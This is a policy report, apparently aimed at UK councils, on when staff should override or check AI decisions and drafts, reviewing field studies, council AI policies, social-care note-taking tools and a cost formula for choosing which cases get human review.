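Judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, above what it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. Angelova and colleagues reported the same 90% and 10% split in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

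The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar in the data, so a court manager who tracked only override rates couldn't have told the two groups of judges apart. The groups also had similar years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The better and worse judges differed in how they used details that the algorithm left out. Each judge had a report with extra information, such as the defendant's address and any signs of mental illness. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money. The worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, and their decisions gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for serious violence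 while on release, and this didn't reduce misconduct.

The judges had little chance to learn more. They generally decided from the report before the hearing. Hearings took place by video and usually lasted under five minutes, and the judges typically asked the defendant no questions. An officer who has spent twenty minutes on the phone with a resident might do better, but the study can't show this.

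### When staff know more than the system

One explanation fits most of these results. Overrides help when staff have information that the system lacks, such as when an officer learns on the phone that an applicant lost their job last week. They do harm when staff just give different weight to information the system already has, such as when an officer looks at the same income figure as the software and decides that the applicant is probably managing.

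| Study | What staff knew that the system didn't | Does the explanation fit? |
|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | What the caller said, and correct records where the software had read zeros | Yes, if it also covers information the system has misread |
| Grimon and Mills | The new report and recent changes in the family | Yes, though the comparison with the algorithm alone is an estimate |
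| Eiermann and colleagues | The new report, custody arrangements and who made the report | Unclear, because the researchers didn't follow the children |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | The new report | Not obviously, but the test was one that suited the score |
| Angelova and colleagues | Extra details about the defendant | Only for about one judge in ten |

The bail judges are the biggest problem for the explanation. All of them had information that the algorithm lacked, and most of them used it badly. The better and worse judges used the information the algorithm also had in much the same way, so the worse judges' mistakes seem to come partly from how they used the extra information. Staff who have more information than the system therefore also need to know which of it matters.

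There is less evidence that staff do harm when they reweigh the same information the AI used. The closest example is the Los Angeles caseworkers, who replaced many of a benefits chatbot's correct answers with wrong ones. Grimon and Mills think it also helped that the teams they studied knew what went into the score, and they describe their results as consistent with a 2024 paper by Vaccaro and colleagues.

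A council could apply this by asking what information an officer has that the software lacked. If the software misread a payslip, or the applicant has since sent in a letter from their employer, the override is probably good. If the officer only feels that the recommendation is too generous, asking the applicant for more evidence would be safer than refusing.

The field studies may also overstate how much staff would add to the systems councils are buying now. The child-protection scores came from fairly simple statistical models that left out the new report. A current language model can read the whole application, including the covering letter, so an officer reading the same documents may add little beyond catching misreadings. Officers would still know more when they had spoken to the resident, visited the home or heard something from a colleague in housing that nobody had recorded.

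### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

A council could reasonably let staff overrule the AI even if this made decisions slightly less accurate overall. One reason is that a person who loses a benefit may care whether anyone listened, as well as whether the sum was right. But the bail hearings show that a hearing can mean little when the judge has already decided. An officer who phones a resident with no intention of changing a refusal isn't really hearing them.

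Another reason is accountability. An officer who makes a decision can explain it to the resident and answer to a manager for it, which software can't do in the same way. But an AI recommendation can weaken an officer's sense of responsibility. Albright compared bail cases with and without algorithmic recommendations and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the consequences of mistakes for judges, who could share the blame with the algorithm.

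In that case the recommendation encouraged leniency, but the same incentive could make a benefits officer harsher. An officer who grants a reduction when the software recommends refusal will have to explain the decision alone if an auditor objects, but is unlikely to be questioned for going along with the refusal. One caseworker team in Douglas County worried that a supervisor might overturn its decision "because of the score". Holding staff more accountable for overriding the AI than for agreeing with it would discourage them from overruling it.

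The last reason is mercy. Suppose a resident misses the deadline for renewing a council tax reduction because their partner has just died. The software correctly applies the rule and ends the reduction. If the scheme allows it, an officer might extend the reduction anyway. That override doesn't correct an error, and a study of accuracy might count it as a mistake. Mercy couldn't count in an override's favour in the bail study, because the law there gave judges only one aim. Councils often have several aims, so a low accuracy rate for overrides wouldn't by itself show that officers were using them badly.

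Mercy can also be unfair, because an officer may feel more sympathy for someone who writes a moving letter than for someone who can't write well, or who reminds them less of their own family. Personal judgement can also let race influence decisions, as it did with the bail judges. If councillors want officers to make exceptions for bereavement, they could write these into the scheme, so that officers offer them to every bereaved resident and not only to those who mention their loss.

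## What should staff have to check, and how is the check kept real?

Much of the AI-written text that reaches residents passes through a member of staff first. An officer asks the software to draft a complaint reply, reads it and sends it. A social worker records a home visit and files the notes the software makes from it. Councils with written rules for this generally tell staff to check everything but rarely explain what a check involves, and staff interpret the instruction very differently.

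### What councils tell their staff

Many of these rules come from a model policy for councils to adapt, published in 2023 by Socitm, a UK association for people who run technology in public bodies, and ALGIM, which does similar work for councils in New Zealand. Socitm's *Sample corporate policy for the use of generative artificial intelligence* requires staff to review and edit everything the AI generates before using it, and makes them accountable for its accuracy. The same clause appears almost word for word in Ceredigion County Council's *Policy on the use of generative artificial intelligence (GenAI)* and Carmarthenshire County Council's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

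Other councils have written their own versions. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Policy* (Brown, 2026) sets out Edinburgh's rules, which a council committee approved in March 2026. The table also covers Tunbridge Wells Borough Council's *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Tewkesbury Borough Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025), and Newport's new rules on complaints, which Thomas describes in *Council warns residents over using AI to write complaints*. The last row shows the second version of Socitm's shared template.

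| Policy | Who checks | What they must do | Does the check vary with the stakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh | The officer using the text | Verify all of it, and leave out anything doubtful until someone has corrected and approved it | Slightly. AI can't be the only thing that decides who gets a service |
| Tunbridge Wells Borough Council | The officer using the text | Review it "rigorously" for accuracy, bias and ethics | Slightly, with a similar rule on access to services |
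| Tewkesbury Borough Council | A senior officer or team, named in a note on the document | Fact-check it | By type of text. AI may draft reports but not emails |
| Carmarthenshire County Council | The officer using the text | Review and edit it | Yes. Staff must record their reasoning when AI supports a decision affecting people |
| Newport (complaints) | The officer handling the complaint | Review any AI draft | By task. AI may help with drafting but can't decide the outcome |
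| Shared template, version two | The officer, with specialists for complex or high-impact cases | Verify it for accuracy, fairness, bias and appropriateness | Yes, including sampling or later review where a live check is out of proportion |

None of these councils sets a minimum time for checks or tells staff which records to compare a draft with. Tunbridge Wells says that bypassing human oversight may be gross misconduct, but an officer who glances at a draft for ten seconds has arguably complied. Its rule on mistakes may do more good, because staff face no penalty for promptly reporting an honest mistake, while hiding one is misconduct. This gives an officer who notices an error after the letter has gone out a reason to report it.

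Applying the same check to everything also uses time badly. An officer with two hours to check 40 drafts could spend three minutes on each. But if 36 of the drafts answer routine questions and four refuse a council tax reduction, spending one minute on each routine answer would leave 21 minutes for each refusal.

The second version of the template moves in this direction. It adds a section on human oversight and scales record-keeping to risk, so staff needn't log a routine meeting summary in detail but must keep records of uses that could change someone's life. One clause requires staff to review all outputs before use, but a later one accepts that this may be impractical. Councils don't have to adopt the new version. Socitm's *Policy for the use of generative artificial intelligence* says that using the original "remains entirely acceptable".

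Tewkesbury requires staff to write every email themselves and lets them use AI only to correct the grammar or make the text clearer. Someone who has written a reply has at least thought about the answer. But the council also encourages staff to use AI to draft "non-confidential correspondence", so a letter with the same wording could apparently start as an AI draft.

Policies can also fall behind the law. Carmarthenshire's March 2026 policy and Edinburgh's September revision still describe the old Article 22, which the UK replaced in February. This probably doesn't harm residents, because the old rule was stricter, but staff could get a resident's rights wrong.

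### A disputed check in South Dublin

In January 2026 Mark Ward complained in the Dáil, the lower house of Ireland's parliament, where he is a member, about South Dublin County Council's replies to his queries. He had noticed odd language before Christmas and asked whether the council was using AI. According to The Echo's *We do not use 'AI' to generate automated responses*, the council told him that 25 staff had access to AI and used it, under human oversight, to generate content, including replies to elected members. Ward said that some replies made no sense and that he couldn't send them on to constituents.

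The council denied sending automated responses. Its director of digital services, Tommy Kavanagh, said that staff dealt with every query themselves and that a manager approved each reply. When a councillor asked about the policy in July, South Dublin County Council (2026) answered that "an appropriate staff member" must review and approve AI-assisted text before it goes out. This rule could be weaker than the one Kavanagh described if the officer who asked for the draft can also approve it. Managers may still approve replies to politicians in practice.

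Ward hasn't shown that AI wrote the replies, and people can also write letters that make no sense. But the council's defence that a manager approved every reply doesn't really answer him, because if it's true, a manager approved the replies Ward couldn't understand.

The council could settle the matter for any reply if it had kept the AI's draft, the version it sent and the name of the person who approved it. It may not have had a rule requiring this at the time. In May 2025 South Dublin County Council (2025) said it had no overarching plan for AI, and its July 2026 answer doesn't give the date of the new policy.

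### Checking notes in social care

Much more is known about how social workers check AI's work. In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research body that studies the effects of AI on society, published a study of tools that turn recorded conversations into notes or summaries. Its researchers carried out 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, across 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a legal advice organisation. These tools have spread quickly. Parker (2026), an associate director at the institute, reports in *Scribe and prejudice?* that 85 local authorities were using one of them last year.

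Councils made the social worker responsible for checking the notes. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, said at a webinar recorded in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* that some social workers spent two minutes looking for glaring errors and then pasted the text into the council's system. Others went through it line by line, and some of them took so long that the tool saved them no time.

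Social workers caught some serious errors. One tool reported that a person had suicidal thoughts, although the person had never mentioned any, and the social worker removed this before it reached the official record. Staff missed other errors. In Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, a social worker describes notes on a child's file that had the wrong names in them, or someone talking about their cat, because a colleague hadn't proofread them properly.

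Staff were confident they had caught the AI's errors in their own records, so none told the researchers that any had got through. But some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records, and those colleagues may well have been just as confident.

Some problems are harder to spot than a wrong name. Bruff described notes that covered the weather or the family's pets when the important subject was how much a child's parents were arguing, and every sentence in such a note could be true. Parker makes a similar point about mild but persistent gender bias in summaries, which a social worker reading one note at a time might never notice.

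The study can't show how common these errors are, because it is small, the interviewees were mostly enthusiastic users, and the researchers didn't compare notes with recordings. Councils' own evaluations don't help much because they tend to measure time saved. Handwritten notes contain mistakes too, and Parker accepts that AI notes may turn out to be at least as good as an overstretched social worker's. A fair comparison would have someone check both kinds against a recording of the same meeting.

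Some councils have judged the risk too high and banned the tools from processes that the law requires. Some police forces have banned them from joint meetings with social workers and children.

### What to compare a draft with

Telling officers to check for accuracy is of little use unless they have something to check against, and what they need depends on the document.

| Document | Compare it with | An error that is easy to miss |
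|---|---|---|
| Letter giving information | The council's current rules and prices | Last year's charge for a parking permit |
| Complaint reply | The original complaint and the findings of the investigation | The reply deals with two of the resident's three points |
| Case note | The recording, or the social worker's memory on the same day | Something important that the child said and the note leaves out |
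| Recommendation to refuse a benefit | The application and payslips | Weekly pay treated as monthly |

In each case the officer has to start from the evidence and check the draft against it. Reading the draft alone would reveal clumsy wording but not a missing complaint or a misread payslip.

Case notes are the hardest to check because the evidence may not last. If the council deletes the recording, only the people in the room know what was said, and their memories fade. A social worker who checks five notes on Friday afternoon will probably miss more errors than a colleague who checks each note after the visit.

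### Does requiring a check make things worse?

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, thinks policies like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he looked at 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that the policies assume people can do this job, when the research suggests they mostly can't.

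Green worries most about the consequences of this mistake. A public body can promise that a person will check the results, and so adopt a flawed or controversial system it might otherwise reject. The promise reassures the public without fixing the system. When an error gets through, the blame can fall on the person who missed it instead of the company that built the system or the managers who bought it.

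The Ada Lovelace researchers warned that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for errors that started in the software, and Parker notes that social workers are managing risks they may not be able to assess.

A survey experiment also supports part of Green's argument. In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026) showed carers in England one of three versions of a social care assessment, in which the social worker took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked the summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. Meers said at the CELCIS webinar that attitudes were much worse on almost every measure when the scenario didn't mention a check. With a check, carers rated the AI version higher than handwritten notes on transparency and on whether the person could give enough information for a fair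 decision, but lower on privacy and on whether the person felt like more than a case.

Carers in the survey were responding to a sentence saying that a social worker had checked the summary, and had no way of knowing whether the check was any good. A council could therefore gain their trust with a two-minute skim, which is very close to what Green fears.

Green proposes that public bodies show, before adopting a system, that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the planned human oversight. The public would then review the case through a democratic process, and the body could go ahead only with approval. For a tool that recommends refusing council tax reductions, a council might have to show that its own officers, using its own screens, catch most of the wrong recommendations.

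The strongest reply is that people can oversee AI well in some conditions, as child-protection teams in Colorado and the Dutch civil servants seem to have done. If oversight works when staff have good information and enough time, councils should provide both. Rejecting a useful system because its reviewers are imperfect also makes sense only if the existing process is better, and that process may involve an exhausted social worker writing up notes at midnight. Under the shared template, councils should compare AI with current practice, not with an ideal.

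Requiring proof in advance also has drawbacks. A small district council can't run a trial before staff use AI to tidy up a letter about allotments, and some evidence about oversight can come only from real use.

This reply is convincing for low-stakes drafting, where the officer usually knows the right answer and a mistake is easy to correct, but it is weaker for recommendations about individuals. Green asks for evidence that a particular kind of oversight works, and doesn't claim that none can. A council could get some of that evidence with little effort, starting with Bossola's afternoon test, in which a stand-in looks for a planted omission.

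### Keeping reviewers alert

Researchers and regulators have suggested various ways to improve the check itself. A randomised trial directly tested one of them, the on-screen accuracy cues, and found that they helped doctors. The evidence for the measures below is less direct.

#### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An officer could work out an applicant's income from the payslips and type it in before the AI shows its own figure. Someone who sees the AI's figure first may read the payslips only to confirm it. If the officer's figure and the AI's differed, the officer would have to look again.

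All the doctors Chanda and colleagues studied answered first, so we can't tell from the study whether answering first protected them. Teams in Douglas County were also supposed to form a view first, and they mostly explained away risk scores that disagreed with it. Deciding first may therefore make people reject good advice as well as bad.

It also takes longer, because the officer does the work that the AI was meant to save. A council could limit it to the one or two facts that decide the case. Newport may get the benefit without the extra time. Its officers investigate and decide each complaint themselves, and if they do so before asking for a draft, the AI has less chance to influence the outcome, though it can still get the wording wrong.

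#### Giving reasons for agreeing

Many systems prompt officers for a reason only when they reject a recommendation, so agreeing is easier. Prompting for a reason either way would remove that difference. One experiment found that people correct fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them takes extra effort, but it didn't test prompting for a reason in both cases.

When AI supports a decision that affects people, Carmarthenshire requires staff to record a clear rationale for how they used and interpreted its output, whether or not they followed it. But officers could paste "evidence reviewed, agree with recommendation" into every case. A better form would ask for something they could know only by opening the file, such as the date and gross pay on the latest payslip. The completed form would also give the council the record of staff involvement that the ICO expects.

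#### Planted errors

The EDPS recommends putting deliberate errors into the queue. This should keep officers alert, because someone who finds a mistake every day has more reason to expect another. It also lets a manager estimate how many real errors officers miss.

Suppose a manager plants ten errors in a month and the officer catches six of them, along with 12 real errors. If the officer is as good at finding real errors as planted ones, there were about 20 real errors (12 ÷ 0.6), and about eight went out to residents. Ten is a small sample, so the officer's true catch rate could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. The manager would get a more reliable estimate by combining several months or the results for a whole team. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because even careless checkers would catch obvious mistakes.

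Researchers have used planted errors to measure performance, as in the Pakistani trial with doctors. That trial didn't test whether planting errors makes people more careful afterwards, so the EDPS's advice on alertness remains a recommendation. The council also needs a reliable way to withdraw any planted error that an officer misses, or it will send someone a false refusal. It should use training copies of case notes, so that an invented suicide risk never ends up on a real child's file.

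#### Protecting the time

The EDPS also recommends a maximum workload for each shift. The flight simulator studies and the findings on extra effort suggest that busy people check less, but this research didn't test a workload limit.

AI notes make the problem worse if managers reuse the saved time too soon. A social worker who used to write ten notes a week by hand, at an hour each, saves nine hours and 40 minutes a week if each AI draft takes two minutes to check, but five hours if each takes half an hour. If the manager assumes the larger saving and fills it with extra visits, a careful social worker will be nearly five hours short every week, and the easiest way to make up the time is to skim the drafts.

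This is a realistic risk. One manager in the Ada Lovelace study wanted to test whether AI could let social workers go from one home visit a day to two. Parker argues that councils should protect the time saved so that staff can use it for review. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told the CELCIS webinar that the council had never treated its tool as a way to cut costs. Staff in the pilot reported saving up to nine hours a week on average. Morgan hoped a later exercise would show them spending more time with families, but that wouldn't show whether they were checking the notes properly.

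#### Tracking override rates

Managers can easily count how often each officer changes the AI's output. The count is of little use by itself, as the bail study showed, but an extreme rate can still be a warning. If the software gets one recommendation in fifty wrong, there is a 36% chance that 50 in a row are all right, so an officer who has approved 50 in a row may not have missed anything. For 600 in a row, the chance is about one in 180,000, so an officer who has approved 600 without a change has almost certainly let some errors through.

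Setting a target for how often officers change the AI's output would make the measure unreliable, because they would start making trivial changes to reach it. Dumfries and Galloway already requires staff to edit every AI note, so a manager there would learn very little from counting edits. A manager would learn more by sampling each officer's cases, including ones where the officer agreed with the AI, and asking a colleague to decide them again without seeing the AI's answer or the officer's.

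#### A second reviewer

If one reviewer misses 40% of errors, two who work independently should together miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4). New Zealand's government guidance on Digital.govt.nz suggests asking a colleague to review an AI summary before publishing it on a public website. In Dumfries and Galloway, first-line managers review AI-assisted records. Morgan called this "absolutely essential" but gave no figures for what they find.

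Two reviewers rarely work independently. Both may read the same faulty summary. An officer who knows a manager will read a letter may check it less carefully, and the manager may assume the officer has already checked it.

The second reviewer of a case note wasn't present for the conversation either. Morgan wants managers to make sure that each record is personal to the child and doesn't read as if AI wrote it. A manager could spot the paragraph about the cat, but would have to listen to the recording to know that nobody had mentioned suicide. The family would know, so a council could show them the note and ask for corrections, though a parent under investigation may have reasons to dispute an accurate note.

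## How can a council calculate which cases need review?

Even a careful check takes an officer's time, and the officer sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Review is worthwhile only when the errors it fixes matter more than the time it takes and the errors it introduces. A council can use a formula to estimate a threshold error rate for each type of case. If the AI is wrong more often than that, an officer should check its output.

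### Deriving the rule

Take one AI output, such as a draft letter refusing a council tax reduction. The council needs to estimate six things:

- p, the chance that the AI is wrong
- L, the loss if a wrong output goes out uncorrected
- c, the cost of a review
- d, the chance that the reviewer fixes a wrong output
- f, the chance that the reviewer spoils a right one
- M, the loss when that happens

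If the council sends the letter without a review, its expected loss, meaning the average over many similar letters, is pL.

If the council reviews a case, it pays c. It still loses L if the AI was wrong and the reviewer didn't correct it, which has probability p(1 − d). It loses M if the AI was right and the reviewer changed the answer to a wrong one, which has probability (1 − p)f. The expected loss with review is therefore c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fM.

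Review pays when this total is less than pL. Taking p(1 − d)L from both sides leaves:

pdL > c + (1 − p)fM

The left side is the harm that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the cost of the reviewer's time and mistakes. Collecting the terms that contain p gives the rule:

p > (c + fM) / (dL + fM)

### Older versions of the rule

The formula extends a rule from early work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, correct readings and characters that the machine declined to read. Later work usually starts from Chow's 1970 paper on this "reject option". *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) describes the rule as declining to answer when the expected loss from the best answer is greater than the loss from declining. For a council, this means reviewing a case when pL > c, or p > c / L. The longer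 formula gives the same result if the reviewer is perfect (d = 1 and f = 0).

Doctors have had to allow for imperfect checks, because a test can miss a disease or indicate one that isn't there. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) sets out how likely a disease must be before a test is worth doing. In *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (2025), Böttcher and Felder write this threshold in the same form as the council's formula, with a test in place of the officer.

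Medicine also has an upper threshold, above which a doctor should treat the patient without testing. The council's equivalent would be reversing the AI's answer to a resident without reading the case, which nobody should do. If the AI's error rate on some type of application reaches that threshold, the council should stop giving it those applications.

Researchers now apply the same reasoning to language models. *Act or Escalate?* (DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses Chow's rule to work out when a model should pass a decision to a person. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) allows for reviewer mistakes by including the chance that an answer is still wrong after review. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how large that chance is in a real office.

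### Working it through

The figures below are invented. A review takes an officer 12 minutes, which costs £4 at £20 an hour. A wrong refusal costs a household £400, and overturning a correct refusal costs the council the same amount.

| Case | L | M | d | f | Review pays if the AI is wrong more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, typical reviewer | £400 | £400 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 9.2% of the time |
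| Refusal, perfect reviewer | £400 | £400 | 1 | 0 | 1% |
| Refusal, weaker reviewer | £400 | £400 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 17% |
| Message from someone about to lose their home | £20,000 | £400 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| Report of a missed bin | £2 | £2 | 0.6 | 0.05 | Never, as the threshold is above 100% |

In the first row, the top of the formula is £4 + 0.05 × £400 = £24, and the bottom is 0.6 × £400 + 0.05 × £400 = £260. Dividing £24 by £260 gives 9.2%.

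The threshold is lower when reviewers are better, so a council that trains its officers well has reason to review more cases. The homelessness threshold is so low because missing an emergency does far more harm than paying for an unneeded hotel room. Reviewing a missed-bin case costs more than getting it wrong.

L has to include the resident's loss. If the council counted only its own money, a wrong refusal would count as a £400 saving, and the formula would never justify checking a refusal.

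### Why reviewing everything can backfire

If the AI drafts 1,000 refusals and 10 are wrong, the typical reviewer in the table corrects 6 of the 10 but wrongly overturns 5% of the 990 correct ones, or about 50. Review therefore raises the number of wrong decisions from 10 to about 54, and the council's expected loss from £4,000 to about £25,400, including £4,000 for the reviews.

This happens because there are 99 right answers for every wrong one, so a reviewer who spoils even a small share of the right answers will spoil many more cases than they fix. If 100 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong, the same reviewer would fix 60 and spoil 45, and review would just about be worthwhile.

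The council could also reduce the number of correct decisions that officers wrongly change by requiring a colleague's agreement before any change. If the colleague stopped nine in ten of the bad changes and none of the good ones, the two officers would wrongly overturn about 5 correct refusals instead of 50. The threshold would fall from 9.2% to about 2.6%, even after paying for the colleague's time. However, this rule makes overriding the AI more work, so officers might stop proposing good changes as well.

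A smaller M also lowers the threshold. If the officer usually responds to a doubtful refusal by asking the applicant for another payslip, a mistaken doubt might cost only £10 in time and delay, and the threshold would be about 1.9%.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives another reason why reviewers can make results worse. People may treat the AI's view and their own as independent evidence when both come from the same facts. For example, an officer who finds a payslip suspicious may feel surer because the software flagged it too, though both are reacting to the same smudged date. In the paper's mathematical model, people who allow for this overlap always add something to the AI's answer, but if they don't, a good enough AI does better alone.

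A council shouldn't assume its reviewers are as good as the typical reviewer in the table. If they did only as well as the Los Angeles caseworkers in the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, d would be about 0.18 and f about 0.27, and reviewing a refusal would be worthwhile only when the AI was wrong more than 62% of the time. Officers who can check the payslips should do much better.

A council can estimate d by planting errors, and f by having a colleague make a second decision on a sample of cases, as long as the sample includes cases the officer changed. Lonkar recommends recording how many machine errors reviewers correct, how many they accept, how many correct outputs they change, and how many cases they pass on because the evidence is unclear.

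### How often is the AI wrong?

#### Why stated confidence can mislead

A council might ask the AI how confident it is and treat a score of 93% as a 7% chance of error. This takes little effort and gives a separate figure for each case, but the score may be wrong too.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A council that relied on the models' confidence scores might therefore check too many questions about bin days and too few complicated benefit claims.

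On difficult work, an AI system's estimated chance of success can be far from its actual success rate. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 unsolved problems in geometry. Its estimated chance of success averaged 62%, but it succeeded on about 10%. Its estimates tended to be higher for the problems it went on to solve. Unsolved mathematics differs greatly from council tax cases, but the result suggests that such estimates can help staff decide which cases to check first even when the percentages are badly wrong.

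Answering questions from documents is closer to what councils do. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested leading models from six companies on questions about fictional financial documents. The models answered 83% to 89% of questions correctly when given only the relevant files, but 67% to 81% when other files were mixed in. Sánchez also reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. Some of the findings depend on how the study's software marked the answers, but a council whose website holds three years of bin timetables should still test its assistant with all three years in place.

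Some AI systems choose which cases to refer to a person. DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as loans and hotel bookings. They told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and the model either acted on it or referred the case to a person. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would refer half its cases. The estimates ranged from 53% to over 100%, so some models would refer most cases even when the prediction was almost certain to be right. Models from the same company could differ widely.

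If a mistake costs four times as much as a review, Chow's rule is to send a case for review when the AI's chance of being right is below 75%. Telling GPT-5-mini about this cost raised its share of correct choices from 65% to 76%, and also letting it reason for longer raised the share to 87%. Newer models may do better, but a council that leaves the choice to its supplier's software could end up with a threshold that neither the council nor the supplier chose.

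#### Testing the scores

To check whether the scores are calibrated, the council can have experienced officers decide a batch of cases without seeing the AI's answers. It then groups the cases by the AI's confidence score and counts the AI's errors in each group. In this invented example, officers have checked 1,000 draft refusals.

| Average stated confidence | Cases | AI errors | Error rate the score implies | Actual error rate |
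|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 600 | 18 | 3% | 3% |
| 92% | 300 | 36 | 8% | 12% |
| 80% | 100 | 30 | 20% | 30% |

With a threshold of 9.2%, a council that trusted the scores would review only the 100 cases in the bottom row. The observed error rates justify reviewing the middle row too. The middle row's rate is based on only 300 cases, though, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 16%, and the council would want to check more cases before deciding.

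ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, define three ways to summarise such a test. The calibration gap is average confidence minus the share of answers that were right, which is 2.2 percentage points here. The expected calibration error is the average size of the gap in each group, weighted by the number of cases, so overconfidence in one group can't cancel out underconfidence in another. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence adds 0.90 to the total before averaging, while one given with 60% confidence adds 0.36.

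They used these measures to test 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Five had worse Brier scores than someone who guessed every answer and always claimed 25% confidence. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, but the top two had the same Brier score to three decimal places, so this is only weak evidence that accuracy and calibration differ among the best models. Some reasonably accurate models scored poorly, which is stronger evidence that the two abilities differ.

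One overall figure can hide large errors that cancel out. In DiSorbo and Ju's tests, GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy was 80%, close to the true 78%. But its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on spotting abusive comments. A council should therefore test council tax, housing and parking separately, even if they all use the same model.

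#### Random audits

The council can also estimate p without the scores, by checking a random sample of each type of case. Random selection matters because the cases that residents complain about or officers find interesting aren't typical.

If the sample contains no errors, the true error rate could still be above zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple rule for estimating how high a risk could be. After n operations without a complication, the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk is about 3/n. If a council checks 300 cases and finds no errors, the same limit on the AI's error rate is about 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

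The rule assumes that the auditor would have noticed any error. If auditors catch only 60% of errors, 300 checks that find no errors show only that the true error rate is below about 1.7%. Auditors therefore need more time and better evidence than officers doing routine reviews.

A council also needs large samples where mistakes do the most harm. For the homelessness messages, with a threshold of 0.2%, it would need to check about 1,500 messages without finding a mistake before it could justify stopping review. A small council might take years to receive that many, so it should keep reviewing all of them.

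Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, use expert checks to choose a cut-off in advance. Their method is for systems in which one AI writes an answer and another scores it, and the first tries again if the score is too low. Experts mark a set of pilot answers, and a statistical test shows which combinations of minimum score and number of attempts keep errors below a chosen limit. The organisation then uses the combination that passes the test and releases the most answers without review. If none passes, every case goes to a person.

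One test used questions about financial reports and an error limit of 5%. As the number of expert checks grew, the share of questions the system could answer without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simple rules that trusted consistently high scores either broke the 5% limit or released at most 1.3% of answers.

The closer the AI's error rate is to the limit, the more expert checks are needed. Halving the gap requires roughly four times as many checks, so with a 5% limit, a system that is wrong 4% of the time needs about four times as many as one that is wrong 3% of the time. Cho and Sun also prove that running the AI on more cases can't replace expert checks, because it shows only how often answers pass, not whether they are right.

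Any estimate of p can go out of date, because council tax rules change from year to year and, as Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Assurance*, a provider can change a model's behaviour without telling its customers. Lonkar would require fresh testing after any change to the model, its instructions or the review threshold. Between changes, a smaller continuing audit would catch unexpected faults, and one faulty case may reveal a mistake that affects hundreds of residents. The formula doesn't count this benefit, so a council should audit some cases even when their type falls well below the threshold.

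### When there aren't enough reviewers

The formula may select more cases than staff can review. Franc and colleagues show that the best approach is to rank cases by expected loss and accept the AI's answer where that loss is lowest. This holds whether an organisation puts a cost on each review, caps its error rate or limits the number of cases it hands over. If reviewers make mistakes, the council should rank cases by the gain from a review, pdL − (1 − p)fM − c.

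The next example is also invented. It uses the typical reviewer, who can do 45 reviews in a team's nine available hours.

| Type of case | Cases a day | Chance AI is wrong | Gain from each review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing messages the AI marked as not urgent | 20 | 1% | £96 |
| Refusals to self-employed applicants | 15 | 20% | £28 |
| Refusals to applicants with one job | 40 | 12% | £7 |
| Missed-bin reports | 200 | 5% | −£4 |

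Officers would review all 20 housing messages first, even though the AI is rarely wrong about them. They would then review the 15 refusals to self-employed applicants and have time for 10 of the 40 other refusals, but would not review the bin reports. Reviewing the remaining 30 refusals would take six more hours and gain about £216 a day after paying for the officers' time, so the council has a case for more staff.

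A manager might instead ask the team to review all 75 housing messages and refusals in the same nine hours, which leaves about seven minutes for each. If this halved the officers' chance of fixing an error to 0.3, the daily gain would fall from about £2,400 to about £600. Officers would see every case the formula recommends reviewing, but residents would be worse off than if officers had reviewed only 45.

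Ranking needs estimates of p, which a new service doesn't have. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) proposes an algorithm that learns where checks are most useful while staff carry them out. A council could more simply divide its checks evenly among case types for the first month, then move more of them to the types where officers find the most errors.

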